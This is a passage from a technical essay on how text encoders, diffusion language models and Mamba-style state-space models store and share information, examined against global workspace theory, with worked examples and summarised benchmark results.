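Even if every position converged to the same vector, the network would not have a workspace, because broadcast needs processes with different jobs and none would be left. The shared vector would also have lost information, since an average of 4 could have come from 9, 3 and 0 or from three 4s. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) proves that once all positions coincide, the network can do no better than make the same prediction at every position, matching how often each answer occurs. Asked to name all five words of "The old man the boats", it would do best to give "the" a probability of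 0.4 at every position and "old", "man" and "boats" 0.2 each.

Encoders may also make less use of long chains of exchange between positions than their layers allow. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks, then split each model's computation into paths that went through some attention layers and skipped the rest. Paths through a single attention layer scored above 0.8 on memorising labels, 0.6 on sorting letters and 0.65 on a geometry task. Long paths did little better than guessing. The models had at most six layers, so this is weak evidence about large encoders, but it suggests that most of the useful information passes between positions in one or two steps.

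### ModernBERT and the Ettin pairs

Current text encoders do not use full attention in every layer. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, in which only every third layer is global, meaning every token can attend to every other. In the other layers, a token can attend only within a 128-token window, about 64 on either side. This saves computation on long texts. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) notes that ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512.

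*BMFM-DNA* (2025), which applies the same design to DNA sequences, reports 22 layers and 768 numbers per vector. If the first layer is global, such a model has 8 global layers and 14 local ones. At ModernBERT's full length, a position in a local layer reads about one sixty-fourth of the text. It would take about 128 local layers to carry information from one end to the other, but a single global layer can do it. Positions can read the whole text only in the global layers, so a change to a word's vector in layer 2 can affect nearby words in layer 3 but can't reach the far end of the text until layer 4.

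Like a decoder's cache, the store these layers share has no bottleneck. At 8,192 tokens and 768 numbers per token, a layer holds about 6.3 million numbers, and the total grows with the length of the text.

Full attention helps with some tasks. *FlowNIB* (2025) estimated how much information each layer carries about the input and about the correct answer, and found more in bidirectional models than in one-way models of similar or larger size. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), by Weller and colleagues, provides a cleaner comparison with Ettin, a set of encoders and decoders from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, paired so that they differ in as little else as possible. The table gives their scores for retrieval, for MNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and for generation.

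| Parameters | Retrieval: encoder / decoder | MNLI: encoder / decoder | Generation: encoder / decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 30.93 / 29.11 | 79.5 / 77.6 | 35.1 / 36.4 |
| 150 million | 39.97 / 37.71 | 89.2 / 85.6 | 42.9 / 46.2 |
| 400 million | 42.24 / 39.93 | 91.3 / 88.2 | 48.2 / 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 43.35 / 41.70 | 91.8 / 89.9 | 50.7 / 59.0 |

The encoder beats the decoder on retrieval and MNLI at every size, and on MNLI the encoder with 400 million parameters beats even the decoder with 1 billion. The decoder wins on generation, where its lead widens from 1.3 points at the smallest size to 8.3 at the largest.

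The models in each pair differ in training objective as well as mask, since the encoders learned by filling in hidden words and the decoders by predicting the next one. Weller and colleagues also trained finished decoders further as encoders. At 1 billion parameters, the converted model scored 43.24 on retrieval, almost level with the true encoder. On MNLI it scored 89.0, below the true encoder's 91.8 and slightly below the decoder it came from. Letting a model read later words only after it has trained as a decoder evidently does not teach it to use them well for every task. The scores also measure only how well a model uses the words it can read. An encoder could do well on MNLI whether its positions all shared the same content or held hundreds of different contents.

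### What lens studies of image encoders found

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (November 2026) adapted the Jacobian lens to examine what positions hold inside models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, an image encoder with full attention processes the picture as a grid of patches, a connector converts the results, and a causal decoder processes them along with the question. Huang and Wang used one lens for the encoder and another for the decoder.

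Huang and Wang showed 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object to Qwen3-VL-8B, without any question. Averaged over all patches, the object's name became easier to read towards the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable through the connector. It became harder to read at the start of the decoder, then easier again in later layers. Before taking these readings, they subtracted the average vector for a set of ordinary photographs, because otherwise words such as "photo" and "image" came out near the top for almost every picture.

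Huang and Wang also matched single patches to words, and the results look like many separate carriers of content. In a kitchen scene, late in the encoder, the patches over the fruit gave "banana" and "apple", and those over a mug gave "cup". With colour words instead, the same fruit gave "yellow" and "red", and a bowl gave "blue". In a desk scene, the patches over a plant pot gave "cup" at layer 18 and "plant" at layer 25. Every patch could have read every other by then, yet each mostly represented its own part of the image. The maps of these matches somewhat exaggerate the separation, because they show only each patch's best match from a short list of words.

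The encoder lens measures how a change in a patch would affect the decoder's final vectors, so the measurement passes through the rest of the encoder, the connector and the whole decoder. It therefore shows what the decoder can express of the encoder's content, but it does not show that the encoder's own parts share that content. In a training experiment that illustrates the difference, Huang and Wang joined a finished image encoder to a finished decoder and trained only the connection between them. At first, they could hardly identify the object in a picture from the decoder's image vectors. Their results improved as training went on, although the encoder never changed.

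These encoders also do not select content to suit the task. The question enters only at the decoder, so the encoder's vectors are the same whatever the user asks. Huang and Wang looked for a workspace only in the decoder's layers and set its boundaries by hand. They say their results do not yet identify a broadcast mechanism.

A lens can also stay within the encoder. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) examines 19 image classifiers trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories without any text. Its lens runs from the patches to the class token, which is used to predict the category, and gives the direction in a patch vector that most raises each category's score. Murphy and Brostow took directions for the same categories from language models, rotated them to fit the classifier, and added them to every patch. The intended category's score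 rose in all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, by 3.10 on a logarithmic scale, multiplying its odds by about 20. The classifiers' own directions raised it by 13.5. The patches therefore contain directions that control the output, but Murphy and Brostow did not test whether one patch's content changes what other patches represent.

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used a similar lens to measure how different two images look to people. In their encoder, 64 of the 384 directions in an early patch vector account for 76.5% of the class token's sensitivity to the patches. This channel is fairly narrow, but it leads to an output, as in the one-way pipeline that does not meet Butlin and colleagues' broadcast condition.

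As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Jacobian-lens study of a text encoder such as BERT. There is no obvious technical obstacle, because an encoder that fills in hidden words already has a vocabulary output at every position. The lens would have to add up a vector's effects on earlier positions as well as later ones. Researchers could then test whether changing "man" from a noun to a verb at its own position also changes the representations at "old" and "boats". If it did, that would be direct evidence that separate positions work as one store.

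## Diffusion language models: full attention applied repeatedly

A text encoder makes only one pass through its layers, so it has no continuing process in which a content could persist. A diffusion language model runs a similar network many times over the same text, and each pass starts from the previous one's output.

Most open diffusion models use masked diffusion. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe the training as BERT's with one main change. BERT learned with a fixed share of the words hidden, whereas a diffusion model learns with a share t that varies at random between 0 and 1. If x is the full text and z is the same text with masks, training raises the average of

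(1/t) log p(x | z)

where log p(x | z) adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words. Dividing by t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the average. Because training includes texts with almost every word hidden, the model can also write a text that starts as nothing but masks.

### Writing by filling gaps

In each pass, the model predicts a word for every masked position at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, leaves the other positions masked, and runs again on the result. The table shows an invented example with three passes.

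| Pass | Text going in | Most likely words | New words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | The old crew of boats | The, boats |
| 2 | The ▢ ▢ ▢ boats | The old wooden the boats | old, the |
| 3 | The old ▢ the boats | The old man the boats | man |

The second pass mixes two sentences. "Wooden" fits "The old wooden fishing boats", and "the" fits "The old man the boats". The positions exchange information through attention, but the model picks the word at each position without taking into account the words it picks at the others in the same pass. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) lists this independence as a source of error in masked diffusion. Keeping only a few words per pass limits these errors, because in the third pass the model can take "the" into account and drop "wooden".

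In the third pass, the model computes the vector at the masked position with "the boats" already in place. That vector can therefore represent a verb from the start, unlike a causal decoder's vector at "man".

### What crosses from one pass to the next

In the basic form, the model carries only the partly filled text from one pass to the next. It discards all its internal vectors and rebuilds them from the new text. In the example, the third pass has no record that "wooden" was the leading candidate, or of how close the runner-up was. A decoder keeps more of its internal work in its key-value cache. But the words that a diffusion model keeps are available to every position in the next pass, including positions earlier in the text.

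The rebuilt vectors may still resemble the old ones. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the final vectors from consecutive passes of LLaDA-8B, an open masked diffusion model, on ten maths problems. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was roughly 0.96 to 0.99. This is weak evidence that particular content persists, because the model wrote 128 tokens in 64 passes, so only about two tokens changed each time. Vectors can also look similar because they share a large component that has little to do with the text.

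Zhong and colleagues then added a direct route, Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement, which lets the first layer attend to the last layer's vectors from the previous pass. With answers of 256 tokens and one pass per token, the instruction-trained LLaDA's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 78.62% to 83.47%. When they trained only the new components, the score rose to 80.06%. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from retraining the rest of the model, but the vectors seem to contain useful information that is missing from the text.

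Google DeepMind's open model DiffusionGemma has a built-in connection of this kind, called self-conditioning. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model uses each position's predicted probabilities to compute a weighted average of word vectors, which a small feed-forward network processes for use in the next pass. If the probabilities at a position were 0.6 for "wooden" and 0.4 for "man", the average would be 0.6 times the vector for "wooden" plus 0.4 times the vector for "man". The next pass would have information about both candidates, even if the model had kept neither word.

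*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), by Engels and colleagues, examines how much hidden reasoning this allows by measuring the longest chain of computation that does not pass through anything a person can read. This chain is 28.6 times as long in DiffusionGemma as in the decoder it came from, but only 1.1 times as long if the vectors between passes count as readable. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* supports counting them, reporting that the model kept most of its performance when the researchers replaced each vector with its few most likely words. A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, found that the single most likely word was enough, with rare exceptions. The vectors seem to work mostly as a second draft of the text, with a provisional word at each position.

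### Revising earlier words

*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that under plain masked diffusion, a word stays fixed once the model has kept it. The model is trained only to fill in masks, so it gets no practice correcting wrong words. If the first pass had kept "crew" in the third position, later passes would have had to build a sentence around it.

One remedy is remasking, which turns some of the kept words back into masks so that the model can predict them again. Kuleshov and colleagues report that with remasking, the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, rose from 0.40 to 0.66 as the number of passes increased from 1,024 to 4,096. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 and a left-to-right model scored 0.76.

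Another remedy is to replace masks with random words, both in training and at the start of generation. The model must then identify which words are noise, and it can change any of them. DiffusionGemma uses this method, called uniform-state diffusion. In each pass, it accepts predicted words from the most certain position downwards until their total uncertainty reaches a set limit, then fills the other positions with new random words. It stops when the predictions are confident and have not changed since the last pass, which takes about 12 passes on average and never more than 48.

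The partly filled text therefore has some features of a workspace. It persists between passes, every position can read it, and what enters it next depends on what it already contains. With revision, new content can also displace old content. But positions compete only over how soon their words enter. Every position eventually gets a word, so the text does not force a choice among contents as a limited workspace does.

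### Blocks and the return of one-way order

A model with full attention cannot reuse stored keys and values as a decoder does, so most large diffusion models generate text one block at a time. They run several passes over a block, finalize its tokens, store its keys and values, and move on to the next. Attention runs in both directions within a block, but later blocks cannot change earlier ones.

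After DiffusionGemma finishes each 256-token block, it runs the block through the network once more with a causal mask and stores the resulting keys and values. Suppose a block contains "The old man the boats". While the model is writing the block, the vector at "man" can draw on "the boats", but the causal run computes the stored keys and values for "man" from "The old man" alone. The model discards the two-way vectors, so later blocks read the same kind of one-way keys and values that a decoder's cache provides.

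Information can cross a cut in the middle of a block in both directions, but it can cross a cut between two blocks only from left to right. *Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps causal attention and its cache but adds a second component to give each position a compressed summary of the text to its right.

### Diffusion models in use at the end of 2026

The best-known commercial diffusion models are the Mercury series from the company Inception. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that thousands of developers have used Mercury 2 and that dozens of businesses run it in production for search, voice and coding products. Mercury 3 followed in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it writes 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms the fast models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. Mercury is available only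 as a service, so outside researchers cannot inspect its internal vectors.

The table lists the main models with published weights. The block sizes come from Kuleshov and colleagues and from *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which give different figures for Nemotron.

| Model | Parameters | Starts from | Tokens per block | Decoder it came from |
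|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8–100 billion | masks | 32 | none (8-billion version) |
| Dream | 7 billion | masks | 32 | Qwen2.5 |
| Nemotron Diffusion | 3–35 billion | masks | 16 or 32 | Mistral and Nemotron |
| DiffusionGemma | 26 billion | random words | 256 | Gemma 4 |

Google describes DiffusionGemma as experimental. Kuleshov and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained a diffusion language model at the scale of the leading left-to-right models.

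### Does the model use its two-way reach?

Small diffusion models learn to use earlier and later context about equally. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied induction, in which a model finds another place with the same context and copies the token there. They trained decoders and masked diffusion models with one to three attention layers and no feed-forward networks. In the test, a sequence of 256 random tokens appeared twice, so the only way to recover a masked token was to find its counterpart in the other copy. In two-layer diffusion models, the repetition raised the log-probability of the right token by 4.13 when the counterpart came earlier and by 4.07 when it came later, multiplying the token's probability by about 60 in either case.

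One attention head in the first layer reads the token just before the mask, and another reads the one just after it. Heads in the second layer use this information to find a position with matching neighbours and copy the token from it. Catruna and Radoi also built prompts in which the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and disabling either first-layer head made them favour the other side's answer.

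Attending in both directions did not make the circuit stronger in each direction. When only the neighbours to the left of the mask were visible, the diffusion models scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the decoders. They outscored the decoders only when neighbours on both sides were visible, with a score of 4.39.

Large models trained on ordinary text behave less symmetrically. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how often the next word a model fixed was the leftmost one still masked. A strict left-to-right order scores 1. When the models fixed their most confident predictions first, LLaDA scored 0.73 and Dream 0.92. Their accuracy on maths problems collapsed when they were made to fix words in random order. Li and colleagues mainly blame the training data, in which later steps depend on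 earlier ones. Further training on long worked solutions raised LLaDA's score to 0.81.

*From AR to Diffusion* (2026) also found that LLaDA fixes tokens in almost left-to-right order when it fixes one per pass, and concludes that attention to the masks ahead is redundant and takes a lot of compute. The order alone does not establish redundancy, because a masked position still has a vector that can represent a provisional prediction after the first few layers, and earlier positions can attend to it. A model could therefore use a provisional prediction of the last word when choosing the first.

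*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares decoders with diffusion models made by retraining those decoders, and identifies the 1,000 internal connections that mattered most for each task. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B and Dream. Overlap is the number of connections in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The last two columns give the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance.

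| Task | Overlap | Average layer in Qwen | Average layer in Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the toy? | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Name a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by making 24 from 4, 6 and 8 as 6 × (8 − 4). The right first number depends on the rest of the expression. The two models share only about 16 of their 1,000 connections on this task, compared with about 324 on the toy question. Disabling the early connections also made Countdown accuracy collapse. Retraining seems to have formed new connections for tasks in which the parts of an answer constrain one another, and kept many of the old ones for other tasks. The contrast is partly due to the tasks themselves, since the answers to the toy and year questions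 come at the end of the text, with nothing to their right for the model to read. In the missing-phrase task, which has text on both sides of the gap, the important computation moved to early layers even though many of the old connections remained.

Attention in diffusion models also depends less on fixed positions. Decoders typically direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, found that in LLaDA and Dream the tokens that attract the most attention change between layers and passes. These tokens are mostly punctuation and formatting marks, so they seem to organise the text more than carry its content. In one example, a main focus in the first layer moved from around position 17 to position 34 after pass 14, and to position 46 after pass 26. This movement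 is also from left to right, as one would expect if the model was filling in the text in that order.

Dai and colleagues then gave the models ten documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. When they moved that document, the main flow of attention moved with it in LLaDA but stayed at the start of the text in the decoder Llama. Accuracy also varied less with the document's position in the diffusion models, with a variance of 10.36 for LLaDA and 5.97 for Dream, against 22.56 for Llama and 12.22 for Qwen. This behavior is closer to that of a workspace, in which relevance should decide what gets in. But LLaDA's advantage over Qwen is small, and the models differ in training data as well as in attention.

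At least one piece of information reaches every position in a diffusion model. After the first attention layer, Catruna and Radoi could use the vector at any single position to estimate what fraction of the text was still masked. When they altered the direction that represents this fraction at a masked position, the model became less certain of its prediction there, as it does when more of the text is masked. However, the model computes the fraction separately at each position, and later layers can recompute it from the other positions. They did not test whether changing it at one position also changes it at the others.

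## State-space models: how the recurrent state is written, kept and read

A causal decoder stores keys and values for every token it has processed, and a basic diffusion model discards its internal vectors after each pass. A state-space layer keeps a fixed array of numbers, the recurrent state, and updates it at every token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the two steps as

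sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ sₜ + Dₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, sₜ is the state after that token, and yₜ is the layer's output. The first equation writes to the state and the second reads from it. Aₜ determines how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ how the new input enters, and Cₜ what the output reads from the new state. Dₜ passes some of the input straight to the output.

In Mamba, the best-known family of state-space models, the layer computes Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the vector at position t, so they vary from token to token. D is usually a learned constant (see the comment in *mamba mixer2*, part of vLLM, a program for running language models).

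### A state of one number

In the invented example below, the state is a single number, and the third column gives Bₜxₜ, the amount that each word adds.

| Word | Share of old state kept | Amount added | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | 10 | 10 |
| old | 0.9 | 4 | 0.9 × 10 + 4 = 13 |
| man | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 × 13 + 2 = 13.7 |
| the | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 × 13.7 + 5 = 6.37 |
| boats | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 × 6.37 + 4 = 7.185 |

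The first word added 10 to the state. By the second "the", the layer has multiplied that contribution by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so 0.81 of the original 10 remains in the state, whose value is now 6.37. The state has no record of which part came from which word, and many other inputs would have produced the same number.

At each token, Mamba computes a positive number Δ that sets how much of the old state it keeps. It multiplies the old state by e^(ΔA), where A is a negative number, and the new input by Δ. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.105 keeps 0.9 of the old state and a Δ of 2.3 keeps 0.1. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a larger Δ therefore makes the layer forget faster and gives the current token more weight. A small Bₜ can still limit how much the new input adds to the state.

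### A state of several numbers

A state of one number can only hold a running total. Mamba instead gives each input number, or channel, a state of N numbers, and Bₜ and Cₜ are also lists of N numbers. Bₜ sets how much of the input is added to each number in the state. To read the state, Mamba multiplies each of its numbers by the matching weight in Cₜ and adds up the results.

Suppose N is 2 and the layer forgets nothing. The first token has input 5 and pattern (1, 0), and the second has input 3 and pattern (0, 1), so the state is (5, 3). A later token can recover the 5 exactly with the weights (1, 0), or the 3 with (0, 1). If a third token adds 10 with the pattern (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (11, 11). The weights (1, 0) now give 11, of which 5 came from the first token and 6 from the third. A state of two numbers has room for only two non-overlapping patterns, so a third must interfere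 with at least one of the others.

When the state holds more than one number, different positions can read different things from it. "Boats" can use different weights from the second "the", and so read a different mixture of the earlier words. But the weights select patterns in the state, not positions in the text, so a later position can recover a particular word only if that word's pattern is still distinct enough from the rest.

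### From S4 to Mamba-3

State-space models come from the study of physical systems that change continuously, where Δ is the length of a time step. The table shows how four versions designed for sequences treat the old state.

| Model | What multiplies the old state | Does it depend on the token? |
|---|---|---|
| S4 (2022) | a structured matrix of complex numbers | no |
| Mamba, or Mamba-1 (2023) | a separate factor for each number | yes |
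| Mamba-2 (2024) | one factor for a whole group of channels | yes |
| Mamba-3 (2026) | one factor for a group, and a rotation of pairs of numbers | yes |

S4 used the same A, B and C at every token, so the weight of an earlier word depended only on how far back it was. If the state were multiplied by 0.9 at each token, the first word would keep 72.9% of its contribution after three more words, whatever they were. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made Δ, B and C depend on the input, so that a layer could keep or ignore a word based on its content. This ruled out a shortcut that had made S4 fast to train, so they wrote a new algorithm to make up for the lost speed.

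Mamba-2 simplified the factors by grouping its channels into heads, usually of 64 or 128 channels, and multiplying everything in a head's state by a single factor. A head therefore cannot drop one part of its state and keep another just by changing this factor. The simplification lets graphics processors do most of the computation as large matrix multiplications, which they handle quickly.

Mamba-3 rotates pairs of numbers in the state by angles that depend on the token, a change that shrinking the numbers alone cannot produce. Its update uses the previous token's input as well as the current one. An optional version called MIMO lets a token write several patterns, typically four, to the same channels at once. The state stays the same size, but each token can change it in more ways.

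### The layer as a mixing matrix

If we substitute the update equation into itself, the state becomes a sum over all the tokens so far. After four tokens it is

s₄ = A₄A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₄A₃B₂x₂ + A₄B₃x₃ + B₄x₄

Each input has passed through every A that came after it. Multiplying by C₄ gives the output. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write this for all positions at once as y = Mx, where the entry of M in row i and column j is

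Mᵢⱼ = Cᵢ Aᵢ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ

when j is no later than i, and zero otherwise. The D term only adds to the diagonal. In the one-number example, with every B and C set to 1, the matrix is as follows. Each row is a position that reads and each column a word that it reads about.

| | The | old | man | the | boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| man | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
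| the | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| boats | 0.0405 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |

The matrix that maps a state-space model's inputs to its outputs has zeros in the upper right, just as a causal mask produces, so the model is as one-directional as a causal decoder.

In Mamba-2, each A is a single retention factor, so the entry is the dot product of Cᵢ and Bⱼ multiplied by the retention factors between the two positions. The dot product corresponds to the match between a query and a key in attention, and x corresponds to the values. The layer is thus a form of masked attention without the softmax, with products of retention factors replacing the 1s in the causal mask. Dao and Gu call this correspondence state space duality.

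Without the softmax, the entries in a row do not have to add up to one, and some can be negative. In ordinary attention, giving more weight to one word takes weight away from the others, so the words compete. A state-space layer has no such competition when it reads. Dao and Gu also stress that their result does not cover ordinary attention. Reproducing the softmax's exponential function exactly in this way would take a state of infinite size.

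### What a fixed state does to a cut

The matrix also shows the effect of passing everything through the state. In the first three columns, the entries for "boats" are 0.0405, 0.045 and 0.05, exactly half the entries for the second "the". Both positions receive the first three words in the same proportions because only one number, 13.7, passes from "man" to the second "the". With attention, a decoder could give most of its weight to "old" at one of these positions and to "man" at the other.

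A larger state loosens the restriction. Dao and Gu prove that with a state of size N, any such corner has rank at most N, meaning that every row in it is a combination of at most N basic rows. So for a given channel, the positions after a cut can draw on at most N independent mixtures of everything before it. In the Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, N is 128, so the limit has no effect until there are more than 128 tokens on each side of the cut.

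*State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* explains that the matrix and the recurrence are two ways to compute the same layer. Dao and Gu's algorithm combines them for speed. It divides the text into blocks, uses the attention-like form within each block, and passes a state from one block to the next. With 64-token blocks, the computer calculates the state only once per block when it processes a prompt, but at every token when it generates text. The outputs are the same apart from rounding, so, as with a decoder, the timing of the computation cannot show whether the state is a workspace.

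### Many states and a residual stream

Each layer in a state-space model has its own recurrent state, rather than all layers sharing one. A layer takes its input from the residual stream at the current position, which already includes what the layers below have read from their own states. Information can therefore move from a lower layer's state to a higher layer's, but not back down.

In a 64-layer state-space model, a result from layer 20 can enter the states of layers 21 to 64, but it can reach the states of layers 1 to 20 only through a word that the model generates. A decoder is also limited in how it can pass results back to earlier layers.

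A layer's state is divided into separate lists of numbers, one for each channel. In the Mamba models with about 2.8 billion parameters, a layer expands the 2,560-number vector at the current position to 5,120 channels. It updates and reads each channel's list separately, multiplies the outputs by a gate computed from the same vector, and combines them into 2,560 numbers for the residual stream. Channels can influence one another when the layer combines their outputs or when a later layer reads them, but not inside the recurrence.

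In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, even the numbers within a single channel's state do not mix. Each is a running total that shrinks at every step and receives new input. The shrinkage factor is specific to each number in Mamba-1 and shared across a head in Mamba-2. Mamba-3's rotations mix the numbers, but only in pairs. If one part of a state represents "man" as a noun and another represents it as a verb, the recurrence has no step that compares them, so any comparison has to happen in the vectors at individual positions.

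The channels in a layer are linked, however, because in the standard design they share the same Bₜ and Cₜ. Each token therefore writes one pattern across the whole layer and reads with one set of weights. Dao and Gu compared this design, in which each head has its own input, with two in which the heads shared a single input but had separate patterns for either writing or reading. In models with about 125 million parameters and states of the same total size, the standard design had a perplexity of 11.66, compared with 12.59 and 12.62 for the alternatives (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better).

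Each position also has a residual stream, as in a transformer. Wang and Reid point out that the stream belongs to one token while the state compresses everything up to that token, and they treat the two as places to look for content at the same time, not as rival memory systems. The residual stream connects all the layers, but the model does not keep it after processing the position, whereas a state lasts from one position to the next but only within its own layer. Content therefore has to pass repeatedly between the two to stay available for long and reach many layers.

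A state-space model has an advantage over a decoder in continuity, because each of its layers begins a position with a state that already combines earlier results, while a decoder has to retrieve them from its cache at each new position. The model does less well as a single carrier, because it has 64 layer states, each with thousands of channels, and persistence alone does not make them act as one store.

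### How large the state is

The size of the whole state is the number of channels times N times the number of layers. Wang and Reid give 64 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers for both Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B. The other figures match configuration files for models of the same shape that users have published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

| | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
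| Channels per layer | 5,120 | 5,120 (80 heads of 64) |
| Numbers per channel (N) | 16 | 128 |
| Numbers per layer | 81,920 | 655,360 |
| Layers | 64 | 64 |
| Numbers in the whole state | 5.2 million | 41.9 million |
| Tokens in a Pythia-2.8B cache of equal size | 32 | 256 |

Dao and Gu's main comparison gives 64 layers for the Mamba-2 model, but an appendix to their paper lists 32. The appendix follows the specifications of GPT-3, in which one layer contains both attention and a feed-forward network. A Mamba model uses two of its own layers in place of each such pair.

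The last row uses 163,840 numbers per token for Pythia-2.8B's key-value cache, which is 64 × 2,560. The Mamba models store N numbers for each of 2 × 2,560 channels in 64 layers, which is 2N times as many. The results are whole numbers because the models have matching shapes.

Pythia-2.8B is a good comparison for the Mamba models because it has the same training data, tokenizer and amount of training. On seven standard tests, which mostly use short texts, Dao and Gu report average scores of 55.7% for Pythia, 59.9% for Mamba-1 and 60.2% for Mamba-2. A fixed-size state evidently does not prevent a model from doing well on short texts.

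In a short text, the state is larger than the cache, so it becomes a bottleneck only as the text grows. After "The old man", Pythia's cache is less than a tenth of the size of Mamba-1's state. After 1,000 tokens, the cache is about 31 times the size of Mamba-1's state and four times the size of Mamba-2's. After 100,000 tokens, those ratios are about 3,100 and 390.

Even then, the state is not small compared with what the model handles at one position. Mamba-2's state has 16,384 times as many numbers as its residual stream vector. If a workspace has to be small compared with everything the system computes, a state-space model's residual stream fits better than its state does, although the stream is not carried from one position to the next.

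These sizes are upper limits on what the state can hold, and models may use much less. Lahoti and colleagues found that the MIMO version of Mamba-3, with 64 numbers per channel, predicted text as well as Mamba-2 with 128. A single token also cannot use the state's full capacity, because a Mamba-2 layer computes the changes to all 655,360 numbers in its state from a vector of only 2,560.

### The convolution buffer

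A Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 layer passes forward a few recent inputs as well as its state. Before updating the state, the layer applies a short convolution, which uses learned weights to mix each channel's current input with its inputs at the three previous positions. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the result as a local memory that feeds into the state. To continue a text, the model therefore has to keep each channel's last three inputs in a small buffer.

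Across 64 layers, this buffer holds about a million numbers, nearly a fifth the size of Mamba-1's state but only about a fortieth the size of Mamba-2's. At the cut after "The old man", it contains the inputs from all three words, separately and without decay. The earlier grid of which positions can read which words left this buffer out. With the buffer included, the second "the" can read the inputs from "The", "old" and "man" as well as the state, and "boats" can read those from "old", "man" and "the".

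The buffer drops each input after three more tokens, but the input can still affect later positions. Each layer's convolution can carry information three positions forward, so the convolutions in 64 layers can together carry it up to 192 positions. Information from further back has to come through a recurrent state or through words the model has generated since.

Mamba-3 omits the convolution. In a test of a 440-million-parameter model, Lahoti and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.72 without it and 15.85 with it. Because the new update also uses the previous token's input, a Mamba-3 layer still has to keep that input for one step.

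## What a fixed-size state selects, forgets and cannot track

A recurrent state has limited capacity, as global workspace theory requires. The theory also requires the workspace's contents to affect what enters next, and it is less clear that a recurrent state does this.

### How Mamba selects

A Mamba layer computes its patterns for writing and reading, and the number Δ that controls forgetting, from its input at the current position and, in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, the convolution buffer. It does not use its previous state to compute these. In the one-number example with "The old man the boats", the layer kept half of its old state of 6.37 at "boats" and added 4. It would have done the same if the old state had been 0 or 1,000.

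*Context-Selective State Space Models* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2025) calls selection that depends only on the current token "token-based selectivity", and illustrates its weakness with the number 111.11. Every digit is the same token, so a layer that selects this way must treat them all alike, although the first digit is worth 100 and the last is worth 0.01.

Higher layers have more information to use, because their input includes what the lower layers have read from their own states. If layer 5 has tracked the position within the number, layer 6 can use that position to set Δ. However, layer 6's own state can affect its later input only through words the model generates.

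In older recurrent networks, stored content affects the gates more directly. The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, computes its gates from the current input and its own previous output, so old content can help keep new content out. This makes training slow, because the gates at each token depend on the result at the previous one and the computer has to work through the text in order. A Mamba layer can compute its settings for every position at once.

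Zattra and colleagues restore some of this feedback in a model called COFFEE, where each number in the state sets its own gate. On a task that required finding an earlier token and copying what followed it, COFFEE was almost perfect with about a hundredth of the parameters and training sequences that Mamba's layer needed. The test was small, though. The restriction that makes fast training possible also prevents any number in a COFFEE layer's state from affecting another number's gate, so one stored item can't shut out another within the layer.

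### The delta rule

DeltaNet takes account of the old state in another way. For each token, the layer computes a key k (a pattern of length 1), a value v to store under that key, and a strength β between 0 and 1. It reads what the state s already holds under the key, and writes only the difference:

new s = s + β (v − k·s) k

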